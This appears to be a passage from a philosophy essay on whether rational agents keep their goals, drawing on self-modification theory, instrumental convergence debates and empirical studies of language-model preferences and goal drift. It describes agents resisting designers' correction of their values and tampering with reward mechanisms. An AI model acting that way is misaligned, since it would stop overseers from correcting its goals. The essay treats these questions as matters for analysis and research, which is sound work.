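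The last method adds paperclips to cakes as though they were worth the same, and it has a more serious problem. A machine that scores itself by whichever goal it has at the time could do better still by adopting a goal that absolutely anything would satisfy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove a result of this kind. They study agents that can rewrite their own utility function, which is the rule an agent uses to score outcomes, and they define three types:

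- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. It can do no better than switch to a function that gives every outcome the top score. In their example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it rewrite its goal so that it gets full marks whatever happens on the board.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present function, but fails to foresee that a new function would change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself, and may damage itself by accident.
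- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present function and does foresee how a new one would change its actions. If it starts out choosing optimally, it will go on choosing optimally by its *original* function, whatever changes it makes to itself.

The realistic agent may still rewrite parts of itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that do no harm by its original standard. The chess program, if it were realistic, would leave the bug alone because its future self would stop trying to win. (It might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it received rewards for games it hadn't won. The theorem covers only changes to the agent's goal.)

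An ignorant agent in the paperclip example would expect to make 10 paperclips tomorrow whatever its goal was by then. It would expect 22 paperclips in total from changing its goal and 20 from keeping it, so it would change its goal and end up with 12.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original utility function. An agent that judges everything by its present goal, and knows what it would do without that goal, won't give it up without gaining something by that goal's standard. This is close to a conceptual truth about realistic agents, but it isn't true of all agents, since the other two types also act on beliefs and goals. We would have to look at how designers built a particular machine to find out which type it is. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who forget about self-modification are likely to build one of the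 faulty types.

Their result also assumes that changing a goal has no effect on how the rest of the world behaves, or on how good an outcome is. The paperclip example breaks this assumption by giving the machine two extra paperclips for changing. Even a realistic agent would change if the bonus were large enough to bring today's total to 21 paperclips, since keeping its goal would yield only 20. Most of Bostrom's exceptions break the assumption too, because in them other people respond to the agent's goals or the agent has preferences about its own goals. The result also depends on perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that having the option to self-modify can harm agents that are less than perfectly rational.

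Realistic agents will also resist their designers' attempts to correct mistakes in the original utility function. An agent that is supposed to learn its values gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning, because further learning would lead it away from its current values.

Critics suspect that the timing problem makes sense only for short-sighted agents, which ignore tomorrow, or for hedonistic ones, which judge tomorrow by the goal they will have then. Southan denies both, saying that the argument isn't about any particular utility function and that dropping a goal need not satisfy anything, as long as it doesn't *dissatisfy* anything.

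Southan seems right about this. A short-sighted machine would never spend today fetching wire for tomorrow's paperclips. Southan, Ward and Semler would call a machine irrational if it was still going to want paperclips tomorrow but didn't fetch the wire. Their view differs from ordinary planning only about futures in which the machine no longer has the goal. Unlike the hedonistic agent, they don't count the 15 cakes as a reason to change.

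But their position is hard to hold consistently. To keep its goal, the machine has to give up two paperclips today, while it still wants them. If the ten it would make tomorrow don't count today, the machine has a reason to change its goal and no reason to keep it. Since Southan thinks keeping a goal is usually rational, tomorrow's paperclips presumably do count. But if they count in favour of keeping the goal, it is odd that losing them doesn't count against dropping it. He could answer that a reason to do something is not always a requirement to do it, and that people can often decline a helpful means without being irrational. This is a good answer when there are other ways to achieve the goal, but a weaker one for Marian, who has only the button.

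### Goals that lapse

Some goals matter to people only while they have them. Derek Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to swim by then. Someone who learned that she was about to lose this desire would have no reason to save it. Ronya's attitude to cake may be similar. But the dying man wants his niece to have the house whether or not he is alive to want it. And a mother who wants her son to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him, even if she knew she would never regret taking it.

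Whether Marian should press the button depends on which kind of goal she has. If she wants the wall to be blue only for as long as she has that desire, she loses nothing if it stays half white after midnight, and the button isn't a means to anything she cares about. If she simply wants the wall to be blue, she should press it. The description "to paint the wall blue" fits both goals.

Southan and his critics probably disagree mainly about what it is to have a goal. Some critics say that if Marian doesn't mind losing her goal, she never really had it, because having a goal includes caring about its future. Southan defines a terminal goal more broadly, as anything an agent pursues for its own sake, partly because nobody knows how a superintelligent machine would care about things. He has since said that "timing" was never quite the right name for the problem, and that he is working on another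 paper about what it is to have a goal.

The broader definition fits ordinary cases better. The swimmer wants to swim, and she will act on that desire by looking for her towel and checking the tide. People also give up serious goals after careful thought. If a pianist decides at forty to stop trying for a concert career, nobody concludes that she never wanted one. Having a goal may require keeping it for *some* time, because an intention that vanished after a few seconds couldn't guide two days of painting. But this very weak requirement would still allow Marian to drop her goal at the end of the first day.

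Bostrom discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, which he doesn't care about at all. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still reason flawlessly about means and ends. An agent that doesn't care what happens after it has lost a goal is surely no stranger than this man. If Bostrom allows that the man can be instrumentally rational, he should allow that the agent can be too.

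So it isn't a conceptual truth that agents try to keep their goals. Omohundro and Bostrom could still be right that most agents do, if most have goals like the mother's. But they would then need a premise about what goals agents usually have, and they had hoped to predict the behaviour of intelligent machines while knowing almost nothing about the machines' goals.

### A norm that covers more than one day

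Suppose Marian decides on Monday to paint the wall blue and drops the idea overnight. On Tuesday she decides to paint it green, on Wednesday yellow, and so on through the summer. At every moment she takes the means to the goal she has, yet at the end of the summer the wall is still unfinished. Something seems wrong with how she is running her life, and means-end coherence can't explain what, because it applies only to the goals and means she has at a single moment.

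Bratman extends his idea of self-government to a norm about how a person's intentions fit together over time. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces. Neither choice is clearly better. Once the man has decided to stay, the reasons on each side are the same as before, so switching would not obviously be a mistake. But if he switched every few days, he would help neither his mother nor the army. Bratman thinks there is some rational pressure on him to stick with his decision, because doing so is part of governing his own life over time.

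This norm is much weaker than goal retention. It allows the young man to change his mind if his mother recovers or if he realizes he was deceiving himself about his motives. Marian violates it by spending the summer half-painting walls, but someone who changes their mind once for a good reason does not.

The norm's implications are less clear when Marian merely fails to press the button. She isn't changing her mind on Monday night, since the goal will just disappear. But if governing her own life includes deciding for herself what she will do next week, she has some reason not to leave this to a button. That reason would favour bad goals as well as good ones, as Bratman's reason for means-end coherence does, though other reasons could easily outweigh it.

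Ferrero explains the authority of past decisions differently. He treats a decision about the future as dividing the work of deliberation between a person's earlier and later selves. Marian thought about the wall on Monday so that she wouldn't have to on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she normally has reason to rely on that decision, much as she might rely on an expert. If she wakes up remembering the decision but with no interest in the wall, she may therefore still have some reason to finish it, unless she finds she wasn't thinking clearly on Monday. Ferrero is more doubtful than Bratman that this amounts to a separate norm about combinations of intentions at different times.

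Southan, Ward and Semler could accept either account, because they deny only that keeping one's goals follows from taking the means to one's ends. Neither account would help Omohundro and Bostrom much, because a machine could be excellent at reasoning about means without caring about governing its own life and without trusting what its earlier self decided.

### How many agents would press it?

Even if no constraint of rationality requires agents to keep their goals, most agents might still do so. Bostrom argues that because keeping a goal makes success more likely, many intelligent agents are likely to try to keep theirs. Gallow points out that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire would help him get many of the things he wants, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because of the work it would take and the risk of failure. Marian's button involves no such work or risk, but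 if she could keep her goal only by sitting up all night reciting "blue", she might reasonably give it up.

What it means for an action to "help", or promote, a goal also needs explaining. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, grants that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Putting up an umbrella full of holes doesn't promote the goal of staying dry, so that goal gives no instrumental reason to do it. Whether nearly all agents have reason to do the same things therefore depends on what counts as promoting a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well the world fits the goal, and argues that neither kind supports Bostrom's alarming conclusions. His main example is acquiring huge amounts of resources, though he thinks the argument also applies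 to other dangerous behaviour.

Suppose the button in Marian's case works nine times in ten. Compared with not pressing, pressing raises her chance of finishing the wall from zero to 90 per cent. But at lunchtime, before she had heard about any of this, she was certain that she would finish, and compared with that, her chance is lower even if she presses. An account based on probability needs a rule for which comparison counts. The first seems right here, because not pressing is her only alternative. It is less obvious what to compare when an agent has thousands of options, many of which would affect its goals in ways it can't foresee.

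Most agents also have more than one terminal goal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites Southan, Ward and Semler along with Gallow and Sharadin as critics of instrumental convergence, and adds that even if staying in existence would help an agent achieve one of its goals, it might not help with its goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. If Marian also wants to be a good sister, and her sister is getting married on Tuesday, she might do better overall without a strong desire to be at home painting.

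Gallow asks how likely an agent is to keep its desires, given that we know nothing about what they are. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia who will end up with one of two things, *a* or *b*. If she keeps her present desires, she will choose between them herself. If she changes her desires, her new ones will make her choose *a*.

Suppose first that Sia cares only about which of the two she gets. If she prefers *a*, she will get it whether or not she changes her desires. If she prefers *b*, she should keep them. So she never has a reason to change her desires, and she has a reason to keep them half the time.

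Now suppose that she may also care about whether her desires change. She can keep her desires and get *a*, keep them and get *b*, or change them and get *a*. If we draw how much she likes each outcome at random from the same range, each is equally likely to be her favourite. She keeps her desires in two of the three outcomes, so she will choose to keep them two times out of three. In the remaining third of cases, she prefers getting *a* with new desires to getting either *a* or *b* with her old ones.

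Gallow claims only that the chance is more than half, because he assumes slightly less about how we draw Sia's desires. He assumes that we don't expect her to like any outcome more than any other, that her liking for an outcome is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others. He also assumes that she maximises expected utility, and so satisfies the axioms of the ideal trader. He proves several general theorems about Sia, but this argument covers only one simple decision. He expects it to apply to many others, because an agent that keeps its desires can usually pick whichever later option it now likes best, while an agent that changes them will choose by its new ones.

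It won't apply to all of them. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as many times as possible, but pressing either button will make her want only to press the other. She could keep her goal only by never pressing the left-hand button, and then she would achieve nothing. But as Sharadin notes, Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals and situations, so an odd exception doesn't refute it.

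More importantly, nobody draws a real agent's desires at random. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, but thinks it reasonable to expect that a machine trained for a particular task is more likely to want to do that task than any other thing it might have wanted. Training could also affect whether the machine wants the task to continue even after its own goals change, as the mother wants her son to stay safe, or only while it has the goal, like the swimmer. Two-thirds is a fair estimate for Sia because we know nothing about her. But we can test a machine that already exists by offering it the button, or by giving it a long task and measuring how far it drifts from its original goal.

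## Language models as agents: coherence as a measured quantity

Researchers have already tested language models in roughly this way. These are programs trained to predict text and then trained further to follow instructions. A developer can give one a goal in words and connect it to tools, such as an account for trading shares. A model told to cut a fund's carbon emissions may then sell shares in oil companies, but it is harder to say whether the model intends to cut emissions.

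### Would it do it anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it.

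They applied the idea to GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 suggested a long yellow fruit and invited the user to guess. Suppose that the word is worth 10 to the model and that hinting costs it 1, because a plain answer would be more helpful (the numbers are only for illustration):

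- Hinting gets the word, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9. A plain answer does not get it and is worth 0.
- If the user were going to say "banana" anyway, a plain answer would be worth 10, which is more than 9. So the model hints in order to get the word.
- If the user were going to say "apple" anyway, a plain answer would still be worth 0. So the model does not intend to make the user say "apple".

GPT-4's behaviour fitted this. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

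The full definition compares the agent's policy, its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, with an alternative policy. The agent intends a set of outcomes if, with those outcomes held fixed as they would be under the actual policy, the alternative would have at least as much expected utility, and if no smaller set would be enough. The definition therefore covers someone who gives to charity for three reasons, none of which would have been enough alone.

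The definition assumes substantial rationality. It evaluates policies by expected utility, and it implies that an agent that achieves its end intends every step its plan required. Means-end coherence is therefore nearly true by definition, as it is for Finlay.

To test GPT-4, Ward and colleagues used a second, behavioural definition, by which a system intends an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions give the same result for a system that always chooses the best policy, however its circumstances change, and switches policies only when another is strictly better. For other systems, the results can differ. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But perhaps it refused because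 it did not identify the explosive until the user named it. Hempel had the same difficulty with Henry's galoshes, since we can infer an aim from behaviour only if we already know something about the agent's beliefs.

### Beliefs, concepts and scores

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that we have good reason to regard many AI systems as intentional agents. He takes a belief to be a representation of how things are, and a desire to be a representation of a state to bring about or a ranking of such states. If we can explain a system well only by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, that is evidence that it has them, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Unlike Dennett in some of his writings, List does not think that being explicable in this way is what makes something an agent.

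One objection is that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still develop beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. He also cites evidence that some models represent places and dates consistently when the wording changes. Whether a particular model has stable beliefs is therefore largely an empirical question.

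*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues for the opposite conclusion. Words have meaning partly because of what speakers intend by them. For instance, the meaning of an ambiguous sentence often depends on what its speaker intended to refer to. The paper argues that language models can't have such intentions. It also argues that they can't have explicit beliefs, because they can't acquire concepts from their training data.

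If this argument works, it applies to any system trained only on such data, and the system's score on a test of coherence, high or low, would not help show whether it has beliefs. The argument depends on what it takes to acquire a concept, and a critic could say that a model that uses "banana" correctly in every context has acquired enough of the concept.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a view from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman on which scores matter much more. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. This is close to Davidson's and Dennett's accounts of interpretation, and it shares their difficulty in saying how much is sufficient.

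### Choosing between a parrot and a policy

In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported on 23 models that had chosen between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model in which the utility of each outcome varies around an average, μ, with a variance σ². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

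Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If they differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it is about 84 per cent. Because each outcome has a single average, the fitted preferences can't go in a circle, so a good fit is evidence that the real choices mostly don't either.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 per cent that coin-tossing would produce. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

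Another test, about means and ends, used 20 small scenarios in which each of two starting points had a set probability of leading to a good or a bad result. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting points according to their likely results, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic. But preferring a starting point that is likely to lead to a good result is much less than taking a means to bring that result about.

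A model that picks "A" or "B" also doesn't have to act on its choice. In August 2026, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 models that had to begin the task they chose. The more capable models again produced fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. When these models were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 across the remaining 14, and a correlation based only on rank order was no longer statistically significant. For choices between professional tasks, the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

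Wang and colleagues prefer the figures that include every model, because they think circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if we only want to know how consistent a model's choices are. But if a model picks whichever option comes first, we have little reason to think it prefers one task to the other, and so little reason to ascribe circular preferences to it.

A different criticism is that these preferences may not influence anything beyond the choices used to measure them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of seven models' choices in pairs held back from the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked highly in some cases but not others,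 if their work was the best submitted. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which was which. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done when the models were urged to do well won 76.8 per cent of the time, so they could have done better.

The models were not necessarily means-end incoherent. Someone can prefer one outcome to another without intending to bring it about, as Finlay's lover of world peace does, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Still, a preference that affects only answers to questions about preferences explains very little. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (May 2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain results described models' later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. So models may have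 preferences that guide their actions, but asking them what they prefer may be a poor way to find those preferences.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, May 2025) tested whether four models would stick to an assigned goal. Each model managed a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. In the simulation, colleagues and clients then sent messages pressing it towards the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the available budget that the model invests in line with its assigned goal. If the share is 80 per cent without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

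When the instructions merely stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Scores were much lower when the instructions said that this was the model's only goal. In a harder test, models were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, some with 64 rounds of profit-seeking, though it sometimes failed to sell a few shares it already held.

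The models mostly drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with filler of the same length, so the length of the text between the instructions and the decision does not explain most of the drift. When the researchers replaced the models' own earlier replies with random strings, the models drifted more as the number of strings grew. The researchers call this only suggestive evidence that models tend to continue whatever pattern is in the record.

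*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the test under pressure, and newer models did better. Over 30 rounds, every model except GPT-4o mini showed almost no drift. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from the assigned goal, many continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In the longest version of the test with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten rounds. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting.

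These scores combine two different failures. At the end of the hardest test, Arike and colleagues asked models what their goal was, and GPT-4o mini usually gave one that departed from its instructions. If its answer was accurate, it had changed its goal and was pursuing the new one quite coherently. But many of the newer models in the temporary-goal tests look more like the man on the windowsill, because they identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it fully. They put new money into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they already held, although their instructions told them to use the whole budget, including those shares.

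GPT-5 mini may be less like him than it seems. It drifted when its instructions did not mention the old shares and stopped drifting when they did. In the first case, it may not have believed that it had to sell them.

The tests may also not measure goal retention. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote their instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. They failed completely to follow the new instructions, but a model that had adopted profit as its own goal would be retaining that goal. The tests measure how well behaviour follows the current instructions, which is the same as goal retention only if the model has adopted those instructions as its goal.

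None of the fund managers had anything like Marian's button, so their behavior did not test Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents will protect their goals. Mazeika and colleagues came closer by asking models to rate futures in which some of their preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their stronger preferences. But these ratings were again only stated preferences, and the researchers do not claim that the models would resist such a change.

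### Wrong in the same way, or in a different way each time

In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail systematically or erratically. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The total error is bias squared plus variance. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10:

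| Model's answers | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 14 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 half the time, 14 half the time | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 half the time, 14 half the time | 0 | 16 | 1 |

The first and third models are equally inaccurate, but only the first looks as though it might be aiming at something else. (For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a similar formula for probabilities.)

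They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. The difficulty of the questions only partly explains this, because even on the same question, a model's longer attempts were more erratic than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic than smaller ones on easy questions but as erratic or more so on the hardest, although this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts.

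Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at complex tasks, they are likely to fail in ways that do not serve any stable goal. But erratic behaviour across attempts differs from incoherence among attitudes. A gambler who made the same circular choices every time would be incoherent but show no variance. A model might also pursue one goal coherently on Monday and another on Tuesday, just as the adviser ranked her meeting places transitively on each day. The model looks much less coherent if we regard it as one agent than if we regard each attempt as a separate agent, in which case the variance is disagreement between agents, like that between Priya, Owen and Maud.

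### A poor agent, or no agent?

Suppose a model chooses between each pair of options in many separate sets of three, and 9 per cent of the sets contain a cycle. The model could have a transitive ranking of every set but choose against it one time in ten. If it does so with probability *e* on each choice, it produces a cycle with probability *e*(1 − *e*), which is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent. It could also have no preferences in 36 per cent of the sets, where it chooses at random, and always follow a transitive ranking in the rest. A quarter of the random sets would contain cycles, which again makes 9 per cent.

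Asking every question twice and counting the changed answers would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict that 18 per cent will change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (October 2026) takes an approach like the first, fitting preferences together with random lapses. This is a sensible way to measure a model's preferences if it has any, but it can't show by itself that the model has them.

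On the empirical answer, the model is an agent that chooses rather badly. The normative answer allows the same description and adds that the model ought to choose better. What a constitutive answer implies depends on its version:

- If agents must mostly conform to transitivity, a high enough rate of cycles counts against calling the model an agent, though 9 per cent may not be high enough.
- If they must be disposed to conform, the cycles matter only if the model would keep them when they were pointed out.
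- If they are merely subject to the standard, no score counts against its being an agent.

A theorist can also define agents as rational, so that no score could be evidence of irrationality. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe a class of artificial agents that always choose the best policy by their own model of the world. They attribute any odd behavior to mistaken beliefs or assumptions, or to unusual preferences. This is true by definition of the agents they describe, but a given language model may not be one of them.

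The two descriptions of the cycles make different predictions. If the model slips at random, its changed answers should be spread evenly over all the sets, whereas if it lacks some preferences, the changes should all fall in the same 36 per cent of sets. An agent may also waver between options it values almost equally, but then it should stop wavering if one of them is made much better. If the model still wavers, we have less reason to say that it was weighing the options at all.

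The descriptions also imply different responses to correction. If an agent with a ranking made a mistake and is shown its three choices, it should usually reverse the one that conflicts with its ranking, and then choose the same way in a new conversation with different wording. A system with no ranking might also remove the cycle, since developers train models to respond to criticism, but it could reverse any of the three choices, and could reverse a different one next time.

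Finally, a real end should affect more than one kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman's result counts against treating the models' ranking of outcomes as a set of ends, because the ranking had no detectable effect on their work. The fund managers that kept the wrong shares are more like poor agents, because they were still putting new money into the right ones. An experimenter could use Ward and colleagues' question to test this further, by telling such a model that the fund will meet its emissions target whatever the model buys. If the model stopped favouring low-emission shares, that would be evidence that it had been buying them to meet the target, even though it had failed to sell the others. If it went on buying them as before, it might only have been continuing a pattern.
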